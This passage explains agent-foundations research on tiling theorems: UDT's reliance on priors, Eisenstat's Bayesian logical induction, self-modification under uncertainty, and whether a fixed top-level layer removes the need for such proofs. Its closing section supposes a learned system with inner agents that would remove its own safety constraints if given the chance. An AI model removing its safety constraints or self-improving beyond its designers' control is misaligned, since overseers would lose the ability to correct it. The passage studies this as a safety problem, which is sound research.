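The theorems also don't guarantee that the agent's confidence in itself is justified. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent faces the button task and believes that it presses with probability ½ on each day, independently of the other days. It is then certain that it will press on some other day, so pressing today and waiting are both worth 1. If it breaks ties by waiting, it never presses. Forcing a later version to press would also be worth exactly 1, so the agent has no wish to modify itself. It therefore trusts its later versions, even though it fails the button test. UDT 1.1 passes because it compares whole policies, and the policy of never pressing is worth 0.

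### A prior for an agent that is still thinking

UDT depends heavily on the prior. In *coherent care*, a February 2026 essay that prepares for his next tiling theorem, Demski calls this "a real cost", because the decision problem does not supply a prior and the agent must have its own. The problem is worse for an agent with limited computing power. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that judged every choice by them would gain little from thinking longer.

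Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. They illustrate this with a variant of the $10 game in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. It should pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, which means if h is below 10/11.
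- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

UDT 1.1 gets both cases right with the same prior. Nobody has yet extended this to what an agent learns by calculation, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent only thinks for longer.

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat proposed treating the inductor's complete list of prices as the observation. A sentence that writes out all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence that the inductor prices on that day. Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction uses this gap. It keeps the inductor's prices for "small" sentences, apart from rounding, and chooses new ones for "large" sentences, which no trader is yet betting on. The new prices obey two main rules:

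- Given that a later price list will be Q, the probability of any sentence is its price in Q.
- Today's price of a sentence is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by the probabilities of those lists.

For example, suppose a sentence's price is 0.5 today and will be either 0.8 or 0.3 tomorrow. The two lists must then have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the price rises to 0.8, the agent has in effect observed the first list and made an ordinary Bayesian update on it. The result is still a logical inductor, because its small prices stay close enough to the original ones.

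The first rule resembles van Fraassen's principle, which fails for sentences about the agent's own later credence. Eisenstat's system avoids contradiction because it requires only propositional coherence, the laws of probability as they apply to "and", "or" and "not". Propositional coherence does not require the system to take into account that a price list determines whether "my price tomorrow is below 0.8" is true.

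These rules still permit a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's and so gives any change probability 0. UDT also needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from each of its actions, which the rules do not provide. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

Demski mentions in *seeking collaborators* that Eisenstat also has a limited tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction. Such an agent comes to prefer its own choices to those of any efficient program that might take over for a fixed number of steps. But the proof covers only programs whose actions the agent can calculate in advance, so it does not address the Vingean part of the problem.

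### Uncertain modifications and errors that average out

All three theorems from March 2025 treat modifications as a separate class of actions that are sure to work. Demski's *Communication & Trust*, from September 2025, drops this division and lets the agent assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since ordinary actions can damage the hardware its program runs on. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

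*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026), a manuscript with no named author, weakens the assumption of faith. Its first theorem allows the value of the description to fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε, and a modification can then be worth at most ε more than the best ordinary action. In the example with X and M, the shortfall is 3, and M is worth exactly 3 more than X.

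A second theorem shows that learning can reduce the shortfall. It concerns agents that test competing recommendations by checking whether they yield the predicted rewards, a design that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023. If such an agent faces the same decision repeatedly, its average shortfall approaches 0.

A vanishing average still allows rare large errors. Suppose the shortfall is 3 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all other rounds. After 10,000 rounds the average is only 0.03, but in round 10,000 the agent would still give up 3 units to modify its later self, and one such round is enough for a permanent modification.

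The remaining steps of the proof need action coordination, which learning alone does not secure. Suppose X is worth 0.9 if A follows and 0.2 if B follows, while Y is worth 0.8 and 0.1. X is better in both cases. But if the agent expects to do B after X and A after Y, then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8. The manuscript offers three ways to deal with this:

- Assume that the agent's choice in one situation does not affect the probabilities of its choices in the other, and that one ordinary action is best whatever it does there.
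- Drop independence, and require that the agent's actual choice be at least as good as any ordinary alternative, whatever it does in the other situation. The agent can check this against its own estimates, but it may miss the best policy overall.
- Have the agent commit itself to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The theorem then needs no assumption about how the values of the pairs are related.

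The first two routes also assume that the action with the highest true value is an ordinary one, not a modification. This is close to what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove. The two routes add that a learning agent will, on average, come to recognise this.

The third route does not need this assumption and is the strongest of the results. The agent does not have to try out modifications, because fine-grained fairness gives each one the same value as some ordinary pair. But the situation must keep recurring with the same average rewards, so an agent that hands over control only once cannot learn this way. The agent must also survive its experiments with the worst pairs.

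All these results assume that a modification changes only one response. The proofs do not cover a successor with its own logical inductor, which would introduce a second set of prices. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem about learning agents to need some restriction on modifications. An agent can never finish observing the consequences of a modification that changes infinitely many responses, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

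### Would a fixed layer make this unnecessary?

The commenter on *seeking collaborators* who favours a learning algorithm with a fixed top level raises a doubt about the whole programme. If the system can never rewrite that level, designers might be able to argue that it is safe without solving the problem of unlimited self-improvement.

Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough, and he would rather prove safety properties of a system as a whole than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. But he questioned how anyone would become confident that the rest of such a system does not improve itself without limit. If designers do not know what algorithm the system has learned, they cannot rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. Proofs about what the system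 converges to would not be enough either, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

The commenter answered that good guarantees for the whole system would imply that its parts are too contained to do this, but also thought that people are not yet competent enough to set up training that would provide such guarantees. A fixed layer may therefore postpone the need for tiling theorems, but only for designers who can show that the layer stays fixed. The layer restricts the changes a system can make, but the system may still prefer to make others. Demski argues in the post that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and have to keep denying it that chance.
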